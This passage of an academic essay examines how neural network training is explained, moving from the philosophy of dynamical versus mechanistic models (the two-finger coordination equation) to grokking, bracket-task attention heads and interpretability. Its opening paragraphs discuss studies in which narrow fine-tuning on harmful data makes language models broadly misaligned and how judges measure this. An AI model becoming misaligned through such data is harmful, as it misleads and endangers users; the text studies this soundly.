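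Many of these studies measure misalignment in a way that has weaknesses. They often use the eight questions from the original work and a second language model as judge, counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and these thresholds, and may not distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. The schedule experiment shows how much a small set of questions can mislead. Li, Dai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between their judge's scores and human ratings. Comparing rates within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing them between studies.

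### The runs that outsiders cannot repeat

The designs that support the strongest causal claims have so far been used on the smallest models. Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens in models with 3 million weights, van der Wal and colleagues repeated runs of models with up to 410 million weights, and O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on each dataset. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights from different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints are not public. The companies that build frontier models don't release their training data or intermediate checkpoints either, so outsiders cannot fork or repeat those runs.

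Small models can stand in for large ones only if the same factors matter at both sizes. *PolyPythias* provides some encouraging evidence, since the amount of linguistic information in its models' representations rose and levelled off in almost the same way at every size it covered. But its largest models were the least consistent and the only ones with failed runs. Barez and colleagues warn that individual abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, even when the average loss falls smoothly, so trends in small models are a limited guide to any particular behaviour in large ones.

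Fine-tuning open models lets outside researchers run experiments closer to realistic scale, but they can't vary the original training of most of these models. They can show that changing the fine-tuning data changes a model's behaviour, but not whether the model would have responded the same way after a different pretraining run.

Narrow fine-tuning also differs from how developers train their products. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary examples. The experiments with added safety examples suggest that mixing would matter, since it greatly weakened the effect. Developers could remove a harmful subset from a large, varied training set and retrain their own models to test how often such subsets produce broad misalignment.

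## Whether a dynamical model explains without describing a mechanism

Most theories of training use a network's starting weights, data or training settings to predict what it will learn, and many don't identify any parts inside the network. Philosophers of cognitive science have argued since the 1990s about whether such models explain a phenomenon or only describe it. Their examples come from human movement and infant development, and much of the debate involves one equation about two moving fingers.

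### Two fingers and a threshold

When people wag both index fingers slowly, they can keep up either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers point inwards and then outwards together. In the alternating (or anti-phase) pattern, the fingers move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If people speed up while alternating, their fingers tend to switch to the in-phase pattern.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled this in 1985 with a single equation for the phase difference $\varphi$ between the fingers, which is 0° in the in-phase pattern and 180° in the alternating one:

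$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive, and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the fingers move faster. Both patterns are rest points, since both sines are zero at 0° and at 180°. To find out whether the alternating pattern survives a small disturbance $\delta$, we can put $\varphi = 180° + \delta$ into the equation. With $\delta$ in radians, $\sin\varphi \approx -\delta$ and $\sin 2\varphi \approx 2\delta$, so

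$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\delta.$$

The disturbance dies away only if $4b > a$, that is, if $b/a > 1/4$. Near 0° the same calculation gives $d\delta/dt \approx -(a + 4b)\,\delta$, so the in-phase pattern is stable at any speed. Moving faster lowers $b/a$, and once the ratio drops below 1/4, only the in-phase pattern is stable.

At slower speeds, the starting phase also matters. Writing the equation as $d\varphi/dt = -\sin\varphi\,(a + 4b\cos\varphi)$ shows another rest point, where $\cos\varphi = -a/4b$. This point is unstable and separates the starting phases that lead to the in-phase pattern from those that lead to the alternating pattern. At $b/a = 1$ it lies at about 104°, so a start at 130° leads to the alternating pattern. At $b/a = 0.3$ it lies at about 146°, so the same start leads to the in-phase pattern. The model also predicts hysteresis, as Zednik (2011) points out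 in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*. Someone who has switched to the in-phase pattern will not switch back on slowing down, because that pattern is stable at every speed.

The equation has the same form as gradient flow. If $V(\varphi) = -a\cos\varphi - b\cos 2\varphi$, then $d\varphi/dt = -dV/d\varphi$, so the phase moves downhill on $V$ as weights do on a loss. When $b/a$ is above 1/4, $V$ has two minima, and the starting phase determines which one the fingers settle into, just as the sign of the starting weight determines where the one-weight network settles.

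### Deducing an outcome and explaining it

On the covering-law account, which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948, scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the conditions that preceded it. The finger equation seems to fit this account, since anyone who knows $b/a$ and the starting phase can deduce the final pattern. Walmsley concluded in 2008 that dynamical cognitive scientists generally aim for covering-law explanations. Chemero and Silberstein argued in the same year that a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Variants of the equation also describe animal gaits, speech and coordination between two people, which supports their view.

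It is a weak law, though. Meyer (2019), in *Let Me Explain*, notes that it does not cover people changing from walking to running. Treating deduction as explanation also has an older problem. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, recounts this case and that of a barometer, whose reading predicts a storm without explaining it.

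Kaplan and Craver (2011) concluded in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a dynamical model only redescribes a phenomenon unless it maps onto the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. The finger equation does not meet these requirements, because $\varphi$ and $b/a$ are features of the movement and do not refer to any muscle or neuron.

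The requirement is based on an earlier complaint by Craver, which Zednik quotes. An explanation should show why a relation holds, and therefore when it would change or fail. The finger equation applies to things that behave as coupled oscillators, but we can't tell from the equation whether a particular pair of limbs does. The complaint also applies to neural networks. Nobody knows why the effect of weight decay on the bracket networks changes direction with depth, so nobody can say what the effect would be with four layers.

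Kaplan and Craver offer the requirement as a default that critics may overturn. According to Meyer, they ask critics to say why a mechanistic explanation is inappropriate in a given case, what should replace it, and how to judge the replacement.

### Equations that describe a mechanism

Zednik replies that an equation can describe a law, a mechanism or anything else, depending on what its terms stand for. One of his examples is Thelen and colleagues' model of a mistake that infants make between about 7 and 12 months. After an adult has hidden a toy at place A several times, infants keep reaching for A even when they have just watched the toy go to B. In the model, each location has a level of activation, and the infant reaches for a location whose activation passes a threshold. The input that drives activation is the sum of three terms, which represent the layout of the task, the cue on the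 current trial and the memory of earlier reaches. Zednik interprets these terms as operations of a mechanism for reaching, but he considers the model only a sketch of that mechanism because Thelen and colleagues had not yet located the operations in the brain.

His other example has more parts. Beer simulated an agent with 14 artificial neurons that scans falling objects from side to side, then catches circles and avoids diamonds. Beer split the system's 16 equations into 14 for the agent's brain and two for its surroundings, then explained the scanning by how the brain and surroundings affect each other.

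Models of training divide in a similar way. Nguyen and Reddy's $\beta$ and $w$ stand for two operations of an attention layer, and the vectors in Singh and colleagues' model stand for parts of circuits, so both models describe mechanisms in Zednik's sense. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not describe a mechanism, because it measures complexity by the size of a compressed file, and no part of the transformer has to correspond to that number.

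More surprisingly, the diagonal linear network meets the mapping requirement about as fully as a model can. Its equations don't represent a circuit, but every variable in them is an actual weight, and every dependency follows from the update rule. They describe the training process, a mechanism whose parts are the weights, the examples and the update rule. Kaplan and Craver ask for the mechanism behind the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is that training reached one solution and not another, that mechanism is training, and the circuit in the finished network is part of the outcome.

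An account of training can therefore leave out circuits and still describe a mechanism. The philosophical dispute matters more for accounts that summarize training with a few coarse quantities, such as the overall starting scale or the number of tasks.

### Details that make no difference

Ross (2014) challenges the mapping requirement itself in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Ross argues that a model from neuroscience explains in a way the mechanist framework cannot accommodate, and classes it as what Robert Batterman calls a minimal model. A minimal model explains why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences do not affect the behaviour. Leaving out the parts is therefore not a defect, because the explanation has to show that they are irrelevant.

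The fingers allow a small demonstration. If the two fingers are interchangeable, swapping them turns $\varphi$ into $-\varphi$ and cannot change the dynamics. The right-hand side of the equation must then be an odd function $f$, with $f(-\varphi) = -f(\varphi)$, and it must repeat every 360°. It follows that

$$f(180°) = f(-180°) = -f(180°),$$

which is possible only if $f(180°) = 0$. Oddness also gives $f(0°) = 0$. So the in-phase and alternating patterns are rest points for any two interchangeable oscillators whose phase difference obeys an equation of this kind, whatever their parts. The argument also goes some way to meeting Craver's complaint, because it reveals a condition under which the result could fail. If one finger carried a weight, the symmetry would break and the rest points could shift.

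Woodworth and colleagues' theorem does something similar for training, showing that in the small-scale limit the relative sizes of the starting weights no longer affect the solution. Such a proof is much stronger than finding that a few different networks behave alike. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers had no induction heads, for example, but other internal details may still matter.

### Causes without parts

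Meyer accepts that an explanation has to cite causes and argues, using Woodward's interventionist definition of a cause, that the finger equation does so. In a 1989 experiment by Scholz and Kelso, people moved their fingers in time with cues that the researchers sped up or slowed down, and the alternating pattern lost its stability at high speed, as the equation predicts. Changing the pace changed the phase difference, so on Meyer's reading $b/a$ is a cause of $\varphi$. The equation only has to be invariant, which means that it still holds when someone intervenes on its variables within some range. It doesn't have to be a law without exceptions.

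The barometer fails the same test, since forcing its needle down does not cause a storm. Meyer therefore distinguishes crude prediction, which relies on a correlation, from invariant prediction, which relies on a relation that still holds under interventions.

Woodward himself does not accept the finger model as an explanation. According to Meyer, he objects that the model leaves unclear which structures or relations in the world correspond to the dependencies in the equation. Meyer replies that the equation is about a physical system, a person moving two fingers, and that nobody could test it if it weren't. This reply is only partly convincing, because the experimenters set the pace of the cues and can relate it to $b/a$ only by assuming how $b/a$ depends on pace.

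Training settings have no such gap, because the $\alpha$ in the equations for the diagonal network is the number a researcher enters into the program. Woodward's objection is stronger against quantities that nobody can set. The exponent $b$ in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is such a quantity, because they obtained it by fitting the formula to the transformer's outputs.

#### Whether understanding is enough

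In *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Gervais (2015) agrees with the mechanists that a model does not explain just by predicting successfully, even in counterfactual cases, or by applying to many different systems. But he argues that some models that do not describe a mechanism still provide understanding. He uses De Regt and Dieks's account, on which scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory if they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

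His example is Voss's model of anticipation, which Stepp and colleagues applied to daily rhythms in mammals:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(y) + k\,\big(x(t) - y(t-\tau)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the body's clock and $y$ is a process that follows it, such as body temperature. The coupling term is zero when the value of $y$ a time $\tau$ ago equals the present value of $x$, meaning that $y$ runs ahead of $x$ by $\tau$. The process can therefore anticipate the clock without containing a forecast of it. One can also see, without solving the equations, that $y$ will need time to readjust after the light-dark cycle shifts. Both sides of the dispute agree that the model identifies no biological parts.

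The solvable models of training do well by this standard. In the diagonal network, each weight grows in proportion to its own size. Anyone who understands this can infer that smaller initial weights let the fastest-growing feature get further ahead of the others, which favours solutions that use fewer features. The statistical model that Li and colleagues fitted to depth and weight decay ranks networks well but gives no comparable insight.

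This kind of understanding is not sufficient for explanation, though Gervais leaves this open. He allows a hypothesis to provide understanding before anyone has confirmed it, so a model can do so and later turn out to be wrong. Meyer's appeal to interventions is a more useful guide for neural networks, because researchers can carry out the interventions.

### Which factors pass the three checks

Woodward's account suggests three checks on a proposed difference-maker: whether changing it changes the outcome, whether the relation holds over a range of conditions, and whether a researcher can measure it without identifying components. The table applies these checks to five factors that researchers can set and to circuit efficiency, which they can't set directly.

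| Factor | Changes the outcome | Holds over a range | Measurable without components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation scale | yes | yes, for a given weight decay and length of training | yes |
| Task diversity | yes | direction does, threshold varies | yes |
| Dataset size | yes, in modular addition | yes, across strengths of weight decay | yes |
| Added training strings | yes | untested | yes |
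| Seed | yes | no | yes |
| Circuit efficiency | only when another factor alters it | unclear | not while circuits coexist |

#### Initialisation scale

Initialisation scale passes all three checks, although a broader factor may lie behind it. Woodward asks that a cause be proportional to its effect. Meyer illustrates this with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at another shade of red too.

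Starting scale may be too specific a cause, since Kumar and colleagues almost eliminated grokking by changing the output scale instead. Grokking seems to depend on how far the weights have to move, relative to their size, before the network fits the data.

#### Task diversity

More tasks or classes favour in-context learning in systems as different as Nguyen and Reddy's transformer and a design made of transistors, though their thresholds differ about a hundredfold. But if the number of training steps is fixed, adding items makes each one appear less often, so diversity and repetition change together. To separate their effects, a researcher has to lengthen training in proportion to the number of items.

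The number of items passes the third check because it can be observed without looking inside the network. But Nguyen and Reddy explain its effect in terms of the network's components, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula covers much of the same effect without reference to components.

#### Dataset size and circuit efficiency

Dataset size clearly affected whether networks went back to memorising in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments. It should have this effect only where one solution becomes less efficient than the other as the number of examples grows. Neither counting brackets nor tracking their nesting requires storing individual strings, so there is no similar reason to expect more bracket strings of the same kind to favour one of them.

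The explanation that Varma and colleagues gave depends more on internal details than it appears to. A circuit's efficiency depends on the size of the weights it needs to produce a given output score. While a memorising circuit and an adding circuit coexist in a network, the network's total norm combines the weights of both, so measuring the efficiency of either one requires finding the circuits and deciding which weights belong to each.

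Researchers can avoid this by comparing the norms of whole networks, some of which can only memorise while others mostly add. In principle, this comparison is enough to predict a critical dataset size, but not to follow the switch inside a single network as one circuit grows and the other shrinks. The prediction about dataset size therefore passes the third check, while the account of competing circuits does not. The neural race model also relies on components, since its equations require someone to specify which pathways exist. The local learning coefficient does not rely on them, because researchers estimate it for a whole weight setting.

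#### Added strings and seeds

The added bracket strings have perhaps the clearest effect of any factor in the table, since all 100 networks that Wang and Murfet retrained with almost nested strings learned to count. The researchers removed other strings to make room, so the factor is actually the mixture of strings. The claim is causal, but it is not known how widely it holds.

A seed passes the first check, and passes the third trivially because it is just a number, but it fails the second. Seeds have no meaningful order, and the same seed generally produces different starting weights in a larger network, so we cannot infer anything about the next seed from a result for one. Citing the seed is like citing the exact shade of the card. The difference-maker is some property of the starting weights or the data order that the seed happened to fix, such as the sign of the weight in the one-weight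 network.

### What an equation adds to trial and error

A researcher can discover that a training setting matters just by trying several values. The setting is then a cause by Woodward's definition, but the discovery is hardly an explanation. An equation might be only a neater summary of the trials.

An equation can also show how several factors combine. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, the delay before grokking is $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, for starting scale $\alpha$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Experiments might reveal that stronger weight decay and smaller starting weights both shorten the delay, but the equation shows by how much. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the delay, and so does reducing $\alpha$ from 100 to 10. The equation also predicts the delay for values that nobody has tried.

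Where the equation comes from matters a lot, because deriving it from the update rule requires stating assumptions, and these indicate when the relation may fail. In the one-weight network, for example, the result that every positive starting value leads to 1 assumes infinitely small steps, so it could fail when the steps are large. Craver found this kind of information missing from the finger equation.

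Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is a weaker explanation because it follows from assumptions about how an ideal learner weighs fit against complexity, not from the optimiser's updates. The switch came later than predicted with 256 and 512 urns, and the formula does not explain why. No equation describes the effect of weight decay in the bracket task.

### Curves fitted after the event

A curve with enough adjustable constants can pass close to almost any set of results. If researchers choose the constants after seeing the results, a good fit may reflect only the curve's flexibility. Wurgaft and colleagues are open to this criticism for multiplying the size of one program by five to improve the fit. Lakkapragada's second test of free energy is a clearer failure, because the direction of the fitted line depended on how he detected transitions.

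Fitting a constant is less of a problem when the constant also predicts results it was not fitted to. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent in separately trained perceptrons, and it predicted almost exactly how a transformer's threshold rises with prompt length. Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking also went beyond any results they could have fitted.

However, a model may forecast successfully without explaining the outcome, as a barometer does with the weather. Nolen doubts that we can learn much from such everyday examples about scientific models, which researchers may fit to one dataset and then test on another. But a large network of barometers could also pass that test, even though moving their needles would not change the weather.

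A more important difference from barometer readings is that Wurgaft and colleagues set the number of tasks and the length of training themselves, so the points on their maps record the results of interventions. A curve through those points describes how behaviour responds when someone changes the settings. That is causal information, even though the researchers fitted the curve afterwards and even if it does not show why the network responds as it does.

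### Explaining one run and explaining proportions

Meyer discusses a model by Huang and colleagues in which chance determines which of two types, erythroid or myeloid, an individual bone-marrow cell becomes. Two proteins, GATA1 and PU.1, each promote their own production and suppress the other's. At first the undeveloped state is stable. Changes in the production rates can make it unstable while two other states are stable, one for each cell type. Small random fluctuations then push the cell towards one of them. A difference between the two proteins makes one type more likely.

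Meyer concludes that the valleys themselves cause a cell's fate. That is debatable, since researchers can reshape the valleys only by changing the underlying rates. Either way, the model can explain why most cells in a population become erythroid, but it does not explain why one particular cell did and its neighbour didn't.

Nguyen and Reddy's networks near the threshold are a similar case, since some seeds lead to copying and others never do. A theory that gives only the share of seeds that lead to each outcome may not seem to explain what any single network learns.

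That goes too far, because a large change in the shares has consequences for individual runs. Suppose that 60 of 100 seeds lead to nesting on one dataset and that only 10 of the same 100 do so on another (these are made-up numbers). At most 10 seeds can lead to nesting on both. So at least 50 of the 60 nesting networks would have learned something else on the second dataset. In general, if the shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_1$ the larger, the change of data would have made a difference to at least

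$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}$$

of the runs that learned nesting on the first dataset. When $p_2$ is zero, that means all of them.

This explains why a network learned nesting when it would have learned counting on other data, but not why one seed led to nesting and another to counting on the same data. The cause of that difference has to be something that differed between the seeds.

The finger equation easily explains such contrasts. Above the threshold of 1/4, two trials at the same speed can end in different patterns because they have different starting phases, and phase is a variable in the model. Nguyen and Reddy offer nearly the same kind of explanation with $\beta_0$, which sets how strongly a matching item initially attracts attention. Raising it by 0.1 shortens the time needed to learn copying by about 10%, which could decide the outcome in a close race. But $\beta_0$ describes an operation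 of the attention layer, so this explanation of a single run relies on a component of the network.

Nobody has found such a number for the bracket networks. If the choice of rule is as sensitive to small early changes as the final weights were in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, there may be no short description of the starting weights that predicts it. An explanation of a single run might then have to start from a later checkpoint, after the sensitivity has faded. Researchers can still rerun the same seed with one setting changed, which biologists cannot do with a single cell. The rerun would establish whether the setting mattered to that run, even if no theory could have predicted the result.

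## How dynamical and mechanistic accounts bear on each other

In the bracket task, a network's depth affects how likely it is to learn nesting, but doesn't explain how a particular network rejects a particular string. That network's circuit can explain this, but not why other networks of the same design learned to count. Some explanations need both kinds of account, as when Nguyen and Reddy traced a network's strategy to the starting state of its attention layer. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways to fit the two together.

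### Physics, biology and evolution

Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would start from the equations of training and make quantitative predictions about coarse properties of networks. Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a network mean, and it is still largely qualitative, partly because meaningful concepts are hard to put into mathematics. For example, nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues add a third level, psychology, for a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

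Some researchers expect theories of training dynamics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, and that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability also gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain. After researchers found induction heads and the trigonometric circuit for modular addition, theorists built mathematical models of how training produces them.

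Physics and biology differ mostly in the scale at which they describe things. A theory of training and a description of a circuit also differ in the period they cover, since the theory concerns how the network changed and the description concerns how it works now. Simon and colleagues offer a comparison that fits this second difference better. They hope the theory of training will explain how circuits came to exist, as evolution does for the parts of animals.

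*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It uses these axes to map research on in-context learning and grokking. The trigonometric circuit and Lyu and colleagues' theory of grokking, for example, seem to differ on at least three of them. The circuit consists of components in one trained network, whereas the theory follows the weights as a whole through training and covers a large class of networks. Both can be correct, even though they help to explain the same late jump in accuracy.

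### Reading a finished network

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who needs an AI system to be safe has to understand how its learned parts work together. They recommend the methods of the life sciences, in which researchers break a behaviour into sub-functions, assign each to a part of the system, and test the assignments by manipulating the parts.

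One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing could not have revealed this in advance. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict the effects of other labels.

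The neurons explain how a label changes CLIP's answer, but not why training produced them. A likely reason is that words in a picture often match the text published with it, so reading them helped CLIP fit its training data. Someone could have guessed this from the data alone, but the guess would not have shown that CLIP had learned to rely on written words.

Researchers can also misread the parts they find, as the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra warned in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Her example is the cuckoo, which tricks other birds into raising its chicks. Europeans thought for centuries that these birds were generous hosts, until Darwin studied how such parasites evolve. Saphra argues that researchers who look at a network only at the end of training can be just as wrong about it. A part may be vestigial, like the circuit suspected behind the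 first-symbol rule, or a side effect of learning something else.

In one of her examples, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar internal representations in some language models. This might mean that the models represent grammatical structure, or only that such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. The training history helps to decide between these interpretations. Early in training, models mostly represent short-range patterns, and they learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. This makes it more likely that the models combine phrases hierarchically.

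Biderman and colleagues describe certain neurons in image classifiers as vestigial. These neurons respond to only one class of image, and researchers once hoped to use them to interpret networks. Leavitt and Morcos then found evidence that they made performance worse. Ranadive and colleagues later traced the neurons to an early stage of training, which explained why they existed, but the evidence of harm had been found without this history.

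A simpler way to use a network's training history is to compare the trained network with the untrained one. Biderman and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, can produce plausible interpretations even when the network's weights are still random. If a method finds equally convincing features before training, finding features after training is weak evidence that the network learned them.

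Saphra accepts that researchers can often tell what a neuron responds to without studying how the network was trained, just as people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. She also accepts that causal claims, including those about training, need interventions. She proposes repeating an analysis at several training checkpoints, which takes little extra work when the checkpoints are available.

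### Do the final weights make history redundant?

A defender of purely mechanistic explanation could object that a network's output $f(x;\theta)$ depends only on the input $x$ and the final weights $\theta$. Two runs that end with the same weights will behave identically on every input, however different their training histories. In Woodward's terms, the history is conditionally irrelevant to behaviour given the final weights. Researchers who fully understood those weights would learn nothing more about what the network does from earlier checkpoints.

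The premise is correct, and it also holds for further training. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the current weights, the new data and the optimiser's settings and stored values, but not on how the weights arose.

But people also ask why training produced these weights and what other runs would have produced. In the one-weight network $f(x) = w^x$, knowing that the final weight is 1 is enough to work out that the answer on input 3 is 1. It isn't enough to work out whether the weight started at 0.1 or 3, or that a weight starting at −0.1 would have ended at −1. To answer those questions, a researcher needs the training example, the update equation and the starting weight.

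The objection would also make descriptions of circuits redundant, since the weights determine what every circuit does. Researchers still look for circuits because nobody can understand a billion numbers, and a good description of a circuit picks out the few facts that matter. An explanation can therefore be useful even if someone could in principle calculate the behaviour without it.

Nobody fully understands the weights of a large network, but researchers have hypotheses about parts of it, and the network's training history can be evidence for or against them. For instance, if an attention head formed long after a behaviour appeared, it can't have initially produced that behaviour. If the two appeared together, that is some support for a connection, though far from proof.

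A mechanistic account explains how a finished network turns a given input into an output. The training history can help researchers find that explanation, but it is not part of the computation. A dynamical account can explain why training reached these weights and what would have happened under other conditions, which even complete knowledge of the final circuit doesn't explain.

A similar distinction arises when researchers ask which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. The results can differ because examples seen later in training have more influence on the final model. An example could have a large effect in one run because it came near the end,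 but little effect on average.

### The same algorithm in different components

A circuit found in one network may not exist in the same form in another, or even in the same network a little later in training. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues compared circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The overall mechanisms were consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. Rivière and Trott found that the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word appeared in different layers in runs with different seeds.

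Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the network at the wrong level. It could be true of one checkpoint and false of the next, even though the model still solves the task the same way.

This isn't an argument against mechanistic explanation in general, because an algorithm that survives while its neurons change is still a mechanism at a higher level. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in a larger process or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both descriptions are equally mechanistic.

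Williams and colleagues think the right level of description depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to edit one model needs to know which neurons matter in it, while one who wants to predict what other runs will learn needs a description that still applies when the neurons change. The latter is closer to a dynamical account, because both apply to many networks at once, but it doesn't explain why training keeps arriving at the same algorithm.

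### Heads that predict a rule they may not support

Li and colleagues tested whether attention heads could reveal which bracket rule a network would follow on strings it had never seen. They looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, separated positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far from the other positions. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They did not use any of the unseen strings to choose the heads.

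Among the two- and three-layer networks with at least one such head, 96% rejected more than half of the excluded strings. But only 68% of all the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Rejecting more than half is a loose standard for nesting.

Training settings distinguished nesting networks from others better than the presence of a suitable head did, ranking 95% of pairs correctly compared with 85%. But when Li and colleagues tested combinations of depth and weight decay that they had left out, the heads still ranked 73% of pairs correctly, while the settings did little better than chance. The networks in each of these tests had the same depth and weight decay, so the heads must have carried information about differences that came from the seeds. Training settings therefore predict how often each rule appears, while the heads help to show which rule a particular run has learned.

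The researchers could make such predictions without identifying the right algorithm. A statistical model that used only general properties of the attention, such as how much of it fell near the end of the string, did about as well (88% and 75%), but it needed a large set of networks whose rules the researchers already knew. When someone already has a string like `))((`, it is much easier to test the network on it directly.

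#### What happened when the researchers disabled attention

Most of the heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads attend to the positions up to which closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Sign-matching heads do the same if closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the whole string, but otherwise attend to all the other positions.

| String | Where closing brackets are ahead | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
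|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 |
| `))((` | positions 1, 2 and 3 | positions 1, 2 and 3 | position 4 |

Sign-matching and violation-detecting heads look the same on `()))`, a familiar kind of string, but behave in opposite ways on `))((`, which is of the excluded kind. Sign-matching heads were much more common. Of the networks that had suitable heads on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

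To test whether the heads helped carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a network attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. On the excluded strings, networks with violation-detecting heads became less likely to follow the nesting rule, but networks with sign-matching heads became more likely to. The sign-matching heads therefore seemed to work against nesting, even though both types had been associated with it. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

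This result holds for heads that the researchers classified as sign-matching from their behaviour on the excluded strings. When they instead classified heads on familiar strings, as they had for the main predictions, disabling attention tended to reduce nesting for both types. Part of the reason may be that heads can change type, since a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to marking violations on the excluded ones. So the heads behind the main predictions may have supported the rule after all.

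The experiment with English questions is a simpler case in which a component predicts a network's behaviour without evidence that it supports that behaviour. Networks were more likely to follow the rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary verb if they had an attention head that attended strongly to that verb. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the rule more often than not, and 85% of the networks that followed it had such a head. Disabling these heads in all 59 networks that had them changed how often the networks followed the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

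Even this doesn't prove that the heads do nothing, because other parts of the network could take over when a head is disabled. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain many such backup circuits. They say the bracket networks prove that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it, but they don't claim that this is common.

Evidence from training helped to rule out the explanation that sign-matching heads are vestigial. If they were, weight decay should have made them rarer, but it made them more common. The researchers suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

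Whether such predictions count as mechanistic depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the narrowest technical use of the word requires a causal claim, while a broader use covers any study of a model's internals. Li and colleagues accept that their predictions are mechanistic only in the broader sense, and argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile even without a correct account of the causes.

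### Attempts to join the two

#### Barriers between solutions

Some researchers use the loss landscape to judge whether two networks work the same way. Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2023 that if a barrier of high loss separates two networks, even after allowing for reordered neurons, the networks rely on different mechanisms. This would let researchers detect a difference in mechanism without first finding a circuit in either network.

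Saphra describes a related project in which she and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters. They could predict how a model would generalise by checking which other models it was connected to by a path of low loss. This suggested that the runs had ended in separate basins, but one cluster might have consisted only of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other.

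The finished models could not show whether training runs got trapped in a cluster, but checkpoints from training supported the idea that they could. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the cluster that generalised better. A claim that seemed to concern finished networks therefore depended on how they had changed during training.

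Chen and others' experiment with syntactic attention combined the two kinds of account more directly. According to Biderman and colleagues, changing when this attention appeared confirmed that it caused a later jump in grammatical ability. The researchers needed control over training and a description of the mechanism, so that they knew what to suppress. The result was an explanation, both dynamical and mechanistic, in which the formation of one component affects what the model learns next.

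#### The learning coefficient of a single component

The local learning coefficient (LLC) usually covers all of a network's weights, so it can't show which components the data constrain. In 2025, Wang and others introduced a refined version that varies the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the rest fixed. It distinguished the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew.

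Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared measures of this kind with a circuit in a larger model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. They used all 154 of its public checkpoints. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in properly nested strings with four kinds of bracket. They first identified a five-stage circuit using only interventions. They then measured how tightly the model's predictions constrained the weights of each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs).

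They expected the two descriptions to agree because both should reflect how much a component contributes to the network's predictions. Removing the output of a component that contributes more should change the predictions more, and there should be fewer ways to alter its weights without changing the predictions.

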